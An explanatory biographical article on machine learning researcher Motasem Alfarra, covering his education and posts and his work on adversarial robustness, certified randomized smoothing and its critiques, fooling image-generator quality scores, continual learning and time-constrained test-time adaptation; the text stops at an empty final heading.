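# Motasem Alfarra: Career and Research on Robust and Safe Machine Learning

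## Education, research posts and collaborators

Motasem Alfarra is a machine learning researcher at Qualcomm AI Research in Amsterdam. He studies a common failure of trained models, which is that they often do badly on data unlike the data they learned from. Most of his papers deal with neural networks that recognise what is in an image. More recently he has worked on language models, including how to stop small ones that run on phones from giving harmful answers. He completed his doctorate in 2024 at the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, under the computer vision professor Bernard Ghanem.

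Domain shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. A plant-naming app that learned from well-lit photographs might misname a rose photographed in the rain at dusk. An adversarial perturbation is instead a small change to an input, deliberately chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker could shift each pixel in a clear photograph of the same rose by too little for anyone to notice and make the app answer "cabbage". Such changes are easy to find. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019) point out in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* that an attacker sometimes needs only one step, which is to compute the direction in which altering the pixels most increases the model's error and move the image slightly that way.

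An app that is right 99 times in 100 may be good enough for bad weather, but not against an attacker who searches for the case it gets wrong. Alfarra therefore seeks guarantees in much of his work on attacks, and ways to adapt the model in much of his work on domain shift.

### From Kuwait to Amsterdam

Alfarra's homepage gives these dates:

| Period | Place | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | Kuwait University | BSc in electrical engineering; research assistant from July 2017 to May 2018 |
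| 2019–2020 | KAUST | MSc in electrical and computer engineering |
| 2020–2024 | KAUST | PhD in electrical and computer engineering |
| October 2021–February 2022 | University of Oxford | Research visit to Philip Torr's group |
| August 2022–January 2023 | Intel, Munich | Internship in the Embodied AI Lab under Matthias Müller |
| May–September 2023 | Qualcomm AI Research, Amsterdam | Internship in the distributed learning team |
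| Since September 2024 | Qualcomm AI Research, Amsterdam | Machine learning researcher |

Alfarra worked as an assistant at Kuwait University, where he developed algorithms and network simulations, and his department named him its best student two years in a row. According to KAUST's profile of him, he also won the national debating competition and an academic excellence award for 2021/22. He became interested in attacks on neural networks at the start of his time at KAUST. In July 2020, when he had just begun his doctorate, he gave a guest lecture on the subject at Universidad Panamericana in Mexico. The following spring he was a teaching assistant for KAUST's doctoral course in computer vision.

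He returned to Qualcomm a year after his internship there ended. He seems to have presented his thesis in the month he started the job, because KAUST's events calendar lists a session on 3 September 2024 whose abstract opens with the same sentences as his dissertation abstract. He still held the post in June 2026, when *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) listed Qualcomm AI Research as the affiliation of all five authors.

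Alfarra has also helped to organise workshops, mostly on test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a trained model on unlabelled data as that data arrives in use. The first was the *1st Workshop on Test-Time Adaptation*, held in June 2024 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, where he is listed as one of four area chairs. Its organisers argued that learning only during training is not enough, and that as models grow too expensive for most groups to train, adapting a finished one may be the only kind of learning still open to them. He is also listed among the nine organisers of each of two later workshops at major machine learning conferences. These are the *2nd Workshop on Test-Time Adaptation*, at ICML in 2025, and *Catch, Adapt, and Operate*, a workshop on monitoring models as their data drifts, at ICLR in 2026.

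### Ghanem's lab and the recurring co-authors

Ghanem leads KAUST's Image and Video Understanding Lab, where much of the work concerns video. *Research at the Image and Video Understanding Lab (IVUL)*, KAUST's announcement of a talk by Ghanem, mentions tracking objects, detecting activities and finding a particular moment in a recording. The lab also studies the foundations of machine learning, which is where Alfarra's work on guarantees for image classifiers fits. KAUST's profile of Ghanem lists the robustness and certification of neural networks under that heading, along with continual learning, which is training a model on a sequence of data without losing what it learned earlier.

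A few years before Alfarra, Adel Bibi also went from Kuwait University to a doctorate at KAUST. He finished his first degree, in electrical engineering, in 2014, the year Alfarra began his. Bibi did his doctorate in Ghanem's lab, according to KAUST's *Adel Bibi*, and joined Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2020, according to University of Oxford's *Adel Bibi*. Juan C. Pérez instead studied biomedical engineering, earning two degrees from Universidad de los Andes in Colombia.

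The three were already working together by December 2019, the date of the Gabor paper, when Bibi was still at KAUST and Pérez at Los Andes. Pérez, Alfarra and Guillaume Jeanneret, also of Los Andes, contributed equally to the paper. Their co-authors were Bibi, Ali Thabet, Ghanem and Pablo Arbeláez.

The paper borrows from older computer vision. The first layers of an image network slide small filters over the picture, and training normally sets every number in every filter freely. Pérez and colleagues instead gave the filters the form of a Gabor function,

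e^(−σ²(x² + γ²y²)) · cos(λx + ψ),

which draws a patch of stripes that fades away from its centre. Cells in the visual cortex of animals respond to similar patterns. Training then adjusts only a few numbers per group of filters: λ sets the spacing of the stripes, for instance, and a larger σ makes the patch narrower. The authors also worked out a ceiling on how far such a filter can magnify a change in its input (its Lipschitz constant). The ceiling falls as σ grows, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards a large σ. On certain networks robustness to attack improved by almost 18%.

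That figure depends on the attack used, a standard search for harmful changes, and a better search might find some that it missed. A year later, in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) made the same complaint about the field: stronger attacks had broken many earlier defences, which had given people "a false sense of security". Their method instead provides guarantees, and it tunes the amount of random noise to each image.

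This December 2020 paper was also Alfarra's first with Philip Torr, the Oxford professor whose group Bibi had joined two months before. Bibi, who shared first authorship with Alfarra, probably connected the two. Alfarra's own visit to Oxford began ten months after the paper, so the visit continued an existing collaboration.

Rapaka (2021), in *Meet New KAUST Student*, reports that Juan Pérez first came to KAUST as an intern and joined Ghanem's lab as a doctoral student in January 2021. DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, lists four papers he wrote with Alfarra from the first half of 2022, on image-quality scores, face recognition, 3D point clouds and federated learning (training one model across many devices without pooling their data). Gabriel Pérez, an undergraduate, was the first author of the point-cloud paper. Perez, in *GabrielPerezS CV*, recalls that he came to the lab for a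 semester in 2021 with his own project, and that Alfarra and Juan Pérez became interested in it as it developed.

Müller, who supervised the Intel internship, also came from Ghanem's lab, where he completed his doctorate under Ghanem in 2019, according to KAUST's *Matthias Mueller*. Intel's biography of him lists applying what a system learns in simulation to real-world navigation as one of his specialities. Alfarra's first two placements outside KAUST were therefore both in groups where someone from Ghanem's lab already worked.

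### The dissertation

The thesis presents three responses to domain shift, which differ mainly in timing. In robust training, the developer prepares the model for difficult inputs before release so that later changes do less damage. Continual learning means training the model further as new data comes in. Test-time adaptation corrects the model while it is in use, when the right answers are not available.

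KAUST's abstract of the thesis first describes a study of how attackers can fool the scores used to evaluate image generators. It then covers DeformRS and 3DeformRS, which certify that a classifier resists changes such as rotation. The part on continual learning presents SimCS, a method that uses simulated images during training. The part on test-time adaptation presents the anti-adversary layer, which shifts each input in the opposite direction to an attack, and a way to account for speed when evaluating adaptation methods.

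This is a broad use of "domain shift". Fog over a whole city and a malicious edit to one photograph are different problems, and a remedy for one need not help with the other. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), a joint paper that Alfarra lists on his homepage, tested part of the connection. Alfarra and his coauthors trained robust models on several domains, then measured accuracy and robustness on a domain left out of training. Robustness carried over, whether they measured it by attacking the model or by certifying it. In a medical application, adding adversarial examples to the training data also improved accuracy on unseen domains. That result supports treating the two problems together more directly, but it comes from a single application.

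The same paper found that visual similarity between the old domains and the new one, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), was a poor predictor of how well robustness would carry over. Alfarra had shown how to manipulate FID a year earlier.

### Fooling the scores for image generators

Researchers who build image generators need a number for how good the output is, and FID is the usual one. To compute it, they feed a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and record the internal features it produces for each. They treat each set of features as a bell-shaped cloud. If the real images have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the generated ones have mean m and covariance S, then

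FID = ‖μ − m‖² + Tr(Σ + S − 2(ΣS)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A score of zero means that the two clouds have the same centre and spread.

Inception is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* that the score is vulnerable too. (GANs, or generative adversarial networks, were then the leading image generators.) They altered photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 to move the image's features as far as possible from their original values. The altered photographs look the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was 7,929. They then started from random noise and altered it to match the features of real photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID to ImageNet was 1.05, which is close to perfect.

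The older Inception Score, which is higher when the network classifies images confidently and the images cover many classes, failed in the same two ways. It dropped from 250.74 to 2.88 on the altered photographs, and images of noise scored 136.82.

Another of their tests is less convincing. The face generator StyleGANv2 has a setting called truncation that improves image quality by reducing variety. When Alfarra and colleagues used it to produce cleaner-looking faces, FID worsened from 2.65 to 21.81, which they interpreted as a failure to reflect visual quality. But some of the increase is justified, because FID compares whole collections of images, and a set of similar faces is further from the variety of real ones.

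Their fix, R-FID, replaces Inception with a version trained on adversarially perturbed images. Under the same attack, with the same limit of 0.01, the more robust of their two versions gives a score of 4.5. This is only roughly comparable with the earlier 7,929 because the two metrics use different scales. A better comparison is with random noise added to ImageNet, which gives R-FID scores from 16.65 at the mildest level they tried to 198.3 at the heaviest. By that measure, the 0.01 attack has little effect. With a limit of 0.03, however, the score rises to 264.6, which is worse than the score for the heaviest noise. R-FID works for very small perturbations but weakens soon after, and adversarial training offers no way to know in advance how large a perturbation it will withstand.

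## Proving that a classifier resists small input changes

Certified robustness is a guarantee that a model's prediction stays the same for every input change up to a certain size. The certified radius at a given input is the size of the largest change the guarantee covers.

Some programs provide such a guarantee by checking a network's behaviour exactly, but Alfarra and colleagues note that these programs only work on networks with at most three hidden layers. The image networks they wanted to certify have 18 or 50 layers. Most of Alfarra's work on guarantees therefore builds on randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of an input and works with any network architecture.

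### How averaging over noise gives a guarantee

Suppose the plant-naming app adds random noise to a photograph, classifies the result, repeats this thousands of times and answers with the class that has the highest average score. If an attacker alters the photograph slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts slightly. It still mostly overlaps the original distribution, so the average scores cannot change much, and "rose" remains the answer if it was well ahead.

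Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 how large a change the average can withstand. In the form that Alfarra and colleagues use, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

σ is the standard deviation of the normally distributed noise, p_A is the average score of the winning class, and p_B is the average score of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. R is a straight-line distance, so to compare a change with it, one squares the change to every number in the image, adds the squares and takes the square root.

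With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the version in Pal and Sulam (2023), *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*. If the boundary between the classes is flat and lies at distance d from the image, a noisy copy stays on the image's side with probability Φ(d/σ). Substituting this for p_A gives R = d, the distance to the boundary. A flat boundary is the worst case, so with any other shape that gives the same p_A, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same to at least distance R.

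These distances are small. CIFAR10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could change every colour value in a photograph by about 2 brightness levels out of 255, or a single value by half its range.

Nobody can average over all possible noise, so the guarantee is also statistical. Alfarra and his co-authors use 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the winning class and 100,000 more to estimate a lower bound on p_A, with a 0.1% chance of error. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, that bound stays a little below 1, which caps the radius at roughly 4σ.

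A small σ therefore limits how large a change can be certified, but a large σ obscures the image with noise and lowers accuracy. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, measured accuracy on unaltered CIFAR10 images at 85.1% with σ = 0.12 and 67.4% with σ = 0.5. The loss also differs between classes. They cite earlier work in which accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22% as σ rose from 0.12 to 1, while accuracy on ships was still 68%.

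### Choosing the noise for each image

Alfarra, Bibi, Torr and Ghanem argued in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* that the usual practice of using one σ for every image suits some images badly. An image far from any decision boundary could be smoothed with more noise and certified for a larger radius. If an image is close to a boundary, the same noise can push noisy copies of it into the neighbouring class, which lowers p_A and can change the predicted class.

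The table shows the effect with invented numbers for a two-class problem.

| Illustrative image | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Near a boundary | p_A = 0.80, R ≈ 0.42 | p_A = 0.99, R ≈ 0.58 |
| Far from a boundary | p_A = 0.99, R ≈ 1.16 | p_A = 0.999, R ≈ 0.77 |

Less noise gives a larger radius for the first image and a smaller one for the second. A flat boundary would give the same radius in both columns, so the gain from adjusting σ depends on the boundary's curvature and on the 4σ cap.

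The method finds a good σ by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly nudging a number in the direction that improves the result. It starts from the σ used in training. At each step it adds noise to the image, runs the network, computes R from the scores and works out whether a slightly larger or smaller σ would raise R. To make that estimate less erratic, it draws noise of standard size and multiplies it by σ, so that σ enters the calculation as an ordinary factor. Most experiments used just one noisy copy per step. After the last step, the method fixes σ and estimates the radius with the usual 100,000 copies.

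The search takes little time compared with the certification itself. It raised the average time per image from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on CIFAR10 and from 109.5 to 136 seconds on ImageNet. The chosen values vary considerably between images. The search changed the value from 0.5 to 0.368 for one image and from 0.25 to 0.423 for another.

Alfarra and his coauthors measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Their strongest baseline at radius 0.5 was SmoothAdv, an existing method that trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples. Choosing σ for each image, without retraining, raised SmoothAdv's certified accuracy at that radius from 46.7% to 52.1% on CIFAR10 and from 54.6% to 57.4% on ImageNet.

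The paper's abstract reports gains of 9 and 6 points over the strongest baseline with retraining. The detailed results show smaller gains for SmoothAdv, of 6.1 and 4.2 points. The 9-point figure matches the CIFAR10 gain over MACER, which was a weaker baseline at this radius. On CIFAR10, retraining added only 0.7 points to SmoothAdv's result, so nearly all of SmoothAdv's gain came from choosing σ at certification.

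The retraining method also uses the σ that gives the largest radius as the training noise. Pal and Sulam later found that setting the two noise levels separately improved results on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so training may offer larger gains than this method achieves.

### Why the ordinary certificate fails

The formula for R assumes that the classifier uses the same σ on the original image and the altered one. If σ depends on the image, the altered image may get a different σ, and the proof no longer applies.

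Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in two dimensions. A classifier outputs "1" inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and "0" everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), almost all noise lands outside the circle however large σ is, so the search keeps increasing σ. By σ = 50, the formula gives a radius of about 180, so the supposedly certified region includes the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 moves to a smaller σ, and the output is "1" instead of "0".

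They concede that this case is a bit extreme. Their more general objection is that, because images have so many dimensions, even a more careful proof that accounted for differences in σ would allow it to differ very little between two neighbouring images.

The reason is that random noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the length of the noise varies by only about 1.3% from one draw to the next. If noise is added to the same image at two values of σ that differ by 5%, the noisy images form two thin shells that barely overlap. A network could in principle give one answer on the inner shell and another on the outer one, so the guarantee would fail even for two identical images. For p_A = 0.999, Súkeník and colleagues prove that no certificate is possible if the neighbour's σ is below 95.3% of the original's on CIFAR10, or below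 99.4% on ImageNet.

The theorem covers the worst network with a given p_A. It rules out a proof based on p_A alone, but a real network might still behave consistently. Súkeník and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a noisy search would keep σ so steady between neighbours. That seems right, since the search uses one noisy copy per step, though they argue from the algorithm's design rather than from measurements on images.

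They also built a version that does satisfy the theorem. It sets σ by an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, and σ changes only very slowly as the image changes. On CIFAR10 and MNIST, this version certified more images than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, but was generally worse at higher levels. Accuracy on unaltered images did not improve significantly, and numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. Varying the noise can therefore help within an ordinary proof, but the noise must vary much less freely than in Alfarra's method.

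### Keeping a memory of earlier inputs

Alfarra and colleagues accept that the ordinary certificate does not cover their classifier. In a later version of the paper they added a repair that leaves σ free to vary and instead stores every image the system has classified, with its answer and its certified ball. A new image is then checked against the store:

- If its ball overlaps only balls with the same answer, the system keeps the new answer and radius.
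- If it lies inside an older ball with a different answer, it takes the older answer, and its own ball shrinks to fit inside the older one.
- If it lies outside such a ball but the two balls overlap, it keeps its answer, and its ball shrinks until they no longer do.

Overlapping balls in the store then always have the same answer, but an answer can depend on which inputs came before. For example, suppose two images are 0.6 apart and, on their own, the first would get "cat" with radius 0.7 and the second "dog" with radius 0.4. If the cat image arrives first, the dog image lies inside its ball and gets "cat" with radius 0.1 instead. If the dog image arrives first, both keep their answers, but the cat image's radius falls to 0.2.

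Súkeník and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by choosing the order. They add that two phones with the same model but different histories could classify the same image differently unless they constantly shared their memories. The repair has a further weakness. Ordinary smoothing protects an image the system has never seen, because the altered version must get the answer the original would have got. The memory can enforce that only if the system saw the original first, and an attacker has no reason to submit the original.

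The memory also grows with use, and the system must compare each new image with everything in it. In *ANCER*, a follow-up paper that uses the same repair, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) suggest clearing the memory whenever the model is updated and using faster search methods. They recommend the approach for offline work where speed is not critical.

Alfarra and his co-authors mainly defend the method by reporting that they never found overlapping balls with different answers in their tests on CIFAR10 or ImageNet, so the memory never changed a result and the order of the inputs made no difference. They suggest that images in high dimensions lie very far apart compared with the radii, and that images close enough for their balls to overlap tend to get the same answer.

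But if collisions are that rare, the memory is a weak check. As a counterexample, Súkeník and colleagues propose a method that classifies with almost no noise and gives every CIFAR10 image a radius of 4 or 5. They expect no collisions among the 10,000 test images, so this method would pass the same check and beat every published result. Alfarra and colleagues consider arbitrary radii and argue that large ones would cause collisions and so reduce accuracy. That would be true with enough images, but on a test set without collisions it gives no reason to trust one set of radii over another. The reported gains are better read as evidence about which σ suits an image than as ordinary guarantees.

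### Rotations and 3D scans

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, often by a lot, so a certificate for small pixel changes is of little use against rotation. But a rotation varies only in its angle. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds noise to the angle, averaging the classifier's scores over many randomly rotated copies of the image.

If the random angles are spread evenly between −λ and λ, the prediction is safe for any rotation θ with

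|θ| ≤ λ(p_A − p_B).

The limit holds because rotating the image by θ shifts the window of angles and replaces a fraction |θ|/2λ of them. At worst, p_A falls by that amount and p_B rises by it, so class A stays ahead until |θ| reaches the limit. For example, with λ = 20°, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the prediction cannot change for rotations under 14°.

Adding noise to more numbers extends the same idea to scaling, shifting, shearing and combinations of them. The method also handles every pixel moving independently, but that involves two numbers per pixel, and the certificate then covers only changes too slight to see.

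On ImageNet, DeformRS reached a certified accuracy of 39% for all rotations within ±10°, against 33% for the best earlier method. The comparison is approximate because the two methods assume different attackers. With DeformRS, the attacker can choose the angle but cannot otherwise change the pixels. For shifts of up to 5 pixels, the earlier method did better, with 63.3% against 48.2%. The dispute over data-dependent smoothing does not apply to DeformRS, because each network uses one noise level for all images.

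*3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to point clouds, the sets of 3D coordinates that a laser scanner or depth camera produces. Rotation is simpler to handle in point clouds because each point just gets new coordinates, whereas a rotated photograph has to be fitted back onto a grid of pixels.

The 3DeformRS paper compares its method with 3DCertify, which checks a network without relying on random samples. For rotations of 3° about the vertical axis and objects made of 1,024 points, 3DeformRS certified 100% of the objects that the network classified correctly, while 3DCertify certified 37.1%. 3DCertify certified 97.5% with 16 points, but its bounds become looser as points are added. With 64 points, it took about 89,000 seconds to certify against a 10° rotation, while 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level on the same processor.

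Part of the gap arises because the two methods prove different things. 3DCertify's guarantee is exact, while 3DeformRS's is based on 1,000 samples and has a small chance of error. Pérez and colleagues also tried up to 18 noise levels on each object and kept the largest radius. This makes the noise depend on the input again, so the 100% does not strictly describe one fixed classifier. Still, one would expect the network to be highly robust to a 3° rotation, because it was trained on objects rotated about the same axis.

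### From a ball to a stretched region

A certified ball can extend no further than the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction, even if the classifier would tolerate much larger changes in every other direction. ANCER replaces the ball with an ellipsoid. It gives each number i in the image its own noise level σᵢ, so the region can extend further in directions where the classifier is more stable.

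The method searches for the levels that maximise the region's volume, which amounts to maximising

r · (σ₁σ₂⋯σₙ)^(1/n),

where n is the number of values in the image and r is half the gap Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). It also requires r times the smallest σᵢ to be no less than the best radius found with equal noise. The ellipsoid then contains the old ball, and the larger volume does not come at the expense of the weakest direction.

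Eiras and colleagues report that ANCER reaches a certified accuracy of 77% on CIFAR10 at radius 0.5, up from 66% for the best ball-based result. They counted only the largest ball that fits inside each ellipsoid, so the extra volume did not inflate the score. But ANCER chooses its noise for each image and relies on the memory, so Súkeník and colleagues raise the same objections to it. To limit the effect of input order, Eiras and colleagues had the system decline to answer whenever two regions overlapped.

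### Guarantees in an unfamiliar domain

In 2023 Pal and Sulam still described randomized smoothing as the tool of choice for certifying deep networks. With a fixed noise level, the formula for the certified radius R is valid for any image, whether or not it resembles the training data. However, p_A can differ between images, which changes R.

In the 2023 study, robustness carried over to unseen domains, which is encouraging on that point. But a certificate applies to whatever answer the model gives, even a wrong one. If rain makes the app call the rose a cabbage, smoothing guarantees that the app will also call slightly altered versions of that picture a cabbage.

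## Adapting models after training

With continual learning, the developer would correct the model's mistake about the rose by collecting photographs taken in the rain, having botanists label them, training the model further and sending users an update. With test-time adaptation, the app would have to adjust itself without labels, and name each plant before receiving the next picture.

Further training on rainy photographs can make a model worse at sunny ones, even if every label is right. Without labels, the model learns from its own guesses and can reinforce its mistakes.

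### Simulated streets against forgetting

In *SimCS*, Alfarra, Cai and colleagues (2022) studied forgetting in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on. Alfarra did the work during his Intel internship, and Müller was a co-author. The work is intended for uses such as self-driving cars, where a manufacturer might train the vision system on one city after another and update the cars daily.

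Their test feeds a network labelled street scenes from Germany, India, the United States and Switzerland, in that order. The images arrive in batches of eight, and the network gets four training steps on each batch before the next one replaces it. After the last country, they test the network on all four.

Storing some old images and training on them again limits forgetting, but privacy law may forbid keeping street photographs from another country. SimCS instead adds eight simulated street scenes to each batch of eight real ones. The simulated scenes need no manual labelling, because the simulator records what it drew at each pixel. Training minimises the sum of the errors on the real and simulated images.

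The score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. Plain training scored 40.5%, and adding scenes from a simulator called VIPER raised that to 44.9%. Methods that penalise the network for drifting from its earlier state helped much less, reaching 41.8% at best. Storing 800 real images gave 46.2%, or 48.3% when combined with VIPER. All of these are far below the 59.5% the network reached when it could train on all four countries together for 30 passes.

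The simulated scenes double the computation, but that doesn't explain the gain. On the Indian images, plain training with eight steps per batch scored 39.1%, while SimCS with four scored 43.8%. Most of the gain seems to come from reduced forgetting, since scores rose by 4.9 to 5.9 points on the first three countries but by only 1.5 on Switzerland, which the network had just been trained on.

### Pushing an input away from an attack

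*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) introduced the anti-adversary layer, which is also part of Alfarra's thesis. The layer shifts an image to raise the confidence that an attack would lower. It does not change the network's weights, so it needs no retraining.

In use, the layer has no access to the right answer, so it relies on the network's first answer, ŷ. It adds a change γ to the image x, starting from zero and repeating the step

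γ ← γ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + γ), ŷ)).

Here f is the network, and L is an error that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in ŷ. The gradient ∇L measures how L changes with each value in the image, and the sign function reduces this to whether the value should go up or down. Most experiments used two steps with α = 0.15, for image values between 0 and 1. The layer can therefore change each value by much more than the attacker, who was limited to 8/255, or about 0.03.

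In the reported tests, adding the layer to five CIFAR10 networks already trained to resist attacks raised their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, by about 19 points on average. The best network went from 60.5% to 79.2%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

But the layer strengthens whatever answer the network gives first. If an attacker has made the network classify the rose as a cabbage, the layer makes it more confident in "cabbage". Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the layer can attack the network underneath, so in the worst case the layer adds no protection. They consider this the least realistic kind of attacker and give more weight to attackers who can only submit images and read the outputs.

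In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested this layer and eight other defences that do extra optimisation while the model is in use. They attacked the layer with RayS, which needs only the predicted label. Under this attack, the best network had 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer, so the layer's earlier gain disappeared. This also weakens the argument about realistic attackers, since RayS requires less information than most of the attacks in the original tests.

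They explain that the layer makes the network highly confident almost everywhere. Many attacks search by following small changes in confidence, which the layer mostly removes. The layer may still slow down an attacker who depends on confidence scores, but that attacker can switch to using only the predicted labels. Alfarra and colleagues had tried label-only attacks and measured 86.0% both with and without the layer. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's team used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too early.

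None of the nine defences significantly improved on an ordinary robust network, and four weakened the network they were supposed to protect. Francesco Croce and Evan Shelhamer, two of the paper's four joint first authors, later worked with Alfarra to organise the ICML 2025 workshop on test-time adaptation.

### Charging methods for their time

The re-evaluation also found that the anti-adversary layer made classification eight times slower. Such a delay matters when images keep arriving, but the usual tests of test-time adaptation don't account for it because they supply each batch only after the method has finished the previous one. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023, published at ICML in 2024), Alfarra, Itani and colleagues proposed a test in which new data keep arriving while the method is still running.

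Most of the methods they compared change the network rather than the image. Many image networks rescale their internal values using averages from the training data, and fog or noise makes those averages wrong. AdaBN (2017) replaces them with averages from the incoming images, and BN (2020) blends the two. TENT (2020) also trains the network to give more confident answers, by minimising the entropy

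H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability the network assigns to class k. H is zero when one class gets all the probability. SHOT (2020) minimises entropy too, but it also rewards variety across the predictions, so the network can't simply call every plant a cabbage. SAR (2023) adds a filter to TENT that discards images likely to produce unreliable updates.

In the timed test, batches arrive at a constant rate. In the main experiments, this is the fastest rate at which the unadapted network can classify them. A method adapts on one batch in every C, where C is the time the method takes per batch divided by the interval between batches, rounded up to a whole number.

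If batches arrive every 40 milliseconds and a method takes 120 milliseconds to adapt on each one, then C = 3. The method starts on batch 1 at time zero. It is still busy when batches 2 and 3 arrive at 40 and 80 milliseconds, so it can't adapt on them. It finishes at 120 milliseconds, just as batch 4 arrives. Out of 12 batches, it adapts on batches 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the most recently adapted version of the model makes the predictions for the other eight. Methods that start afresh with each image use the original network for those eight instead.

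The main dataset was ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Tests on it used the most severe level of corruption, batches of 64 images and a ResNet-50 network, which was reset before each new kind of corruption. The table gives average error rates for some of the 15 methods.

| Method | C (average) | Error without time limit | Error with time limit |
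|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| AdaBN | 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| BN | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SHOT | 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| TENT | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

DDA uses an image generator to clean up each picture. It is so slow that the original network makes nearly all the predictions, and the benefit disappears.

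SAR beats SHOT by 3.7 points without a time limit but loses by 4.3 points with one. With the limit, SHOT adapts on about 260 of the roughly 780 batches for each corruption, and SAR on fewer than 100. SAR is slow partly because it computes gradients to choose which images to discard. EATA, which had the lowest error in both tests, also filters images but uses only the network's predictions to do so.

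Speed can't be the whole explanation, since TENT is as fast as SHOT and still lost 4.3 points. SHOT improved slightly when it adapted less often, and the paper suggests that it may not need to update on every batch. A second experiment, in which the corruptions followed one another without a reset, supports this. The time limit lowered SHOT's average error from 88.4% to 78.2% and TENT's from 84.6% to 65.6%. With unlimited time, both had probably adapted too closely to the early corruptions.

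SHOT also beat SAR on ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions take account of depth in the scene, with an error rate of 67.0% against 71.4%. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, SAR remained better, with 59.6% against 62.6%. The reversal therefore does not hold on every dataset, even at full speed. The paper's text also overstates the case for simple methods at one point. It reports that BN beats SAR by 1.7 points on ImageNet-C, but in the paper's table SAR is 3.3 points better.

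### How far the ranking depends on speed and hardware

Alfarra and colleagues compared five methods at different stream speeds, slowing the stream to as little as a sixteenth of its original rate. EATA was best at every speed, which makes it the safest choice of the five if the speed is unknown. The ranking of the other methods depended heavily on speed. SHOT was second and SAR fourth at half the original rate or more, but at an eighth or less, SAR was second and SHOT last.

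To limit the effect of hardware, Alfarra and his co-authors time the unadapted network on the same machine at every step and set the stream's speed accordingly. A faster processor then leaves C unchanged, but only if it speeds up classification and adaptation equally. They also found that C stayed fairly steady during a run.

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, conclude that nobody should generalise a ranking of methods beyond the hardware and setting that produced it. On an Nvidia RTX 4080, SAR took 4.9 times as long as ordinary classification, compared with the earlier average of 8, while a variant of SHOT took 3.0 times as long. The best-performing methods changed again on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer whose processor is less suited to gradient calculations.

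They also criticise the protocol itself. It sets the stream's speed according to the network's own speed, so a larger network gets a slower stream, whereas a real camera's frame rate stays the same. Because the protocol rounds up, a method needing 1.1 intervals misses as many batches as one needing 2. It also assumes that a second copy of the model can classify the missed batches without using extra resources.

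Alfarra and colleagues had partly anticipated the last objection. In an appendix, they allow only one model and replace its missing predictions with random guesses. Error then rises to 89.7% for SHOT and 92.6% for SAR, both worse than no adaptation. BN has the lowest error, at 66.7%.

Sreeram and colleagues built on this stricter version, using fixed times in milliseconds and keeping the latest batch in memory until the method can process it. With the stream at full speed and missed batches counted as wrong, AdaBN reached 30.8% accuracy, the unadapted network 18.2%, the SHOT variant 13.5% and SAR 7.8%. SHOT thus still beat SAR on different hardware and under different rules, but at that speed both were less accurate than the unadapted network. When batches arrived a quarter as often, the ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking without a time limit.

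### Missing sound and repeated frames

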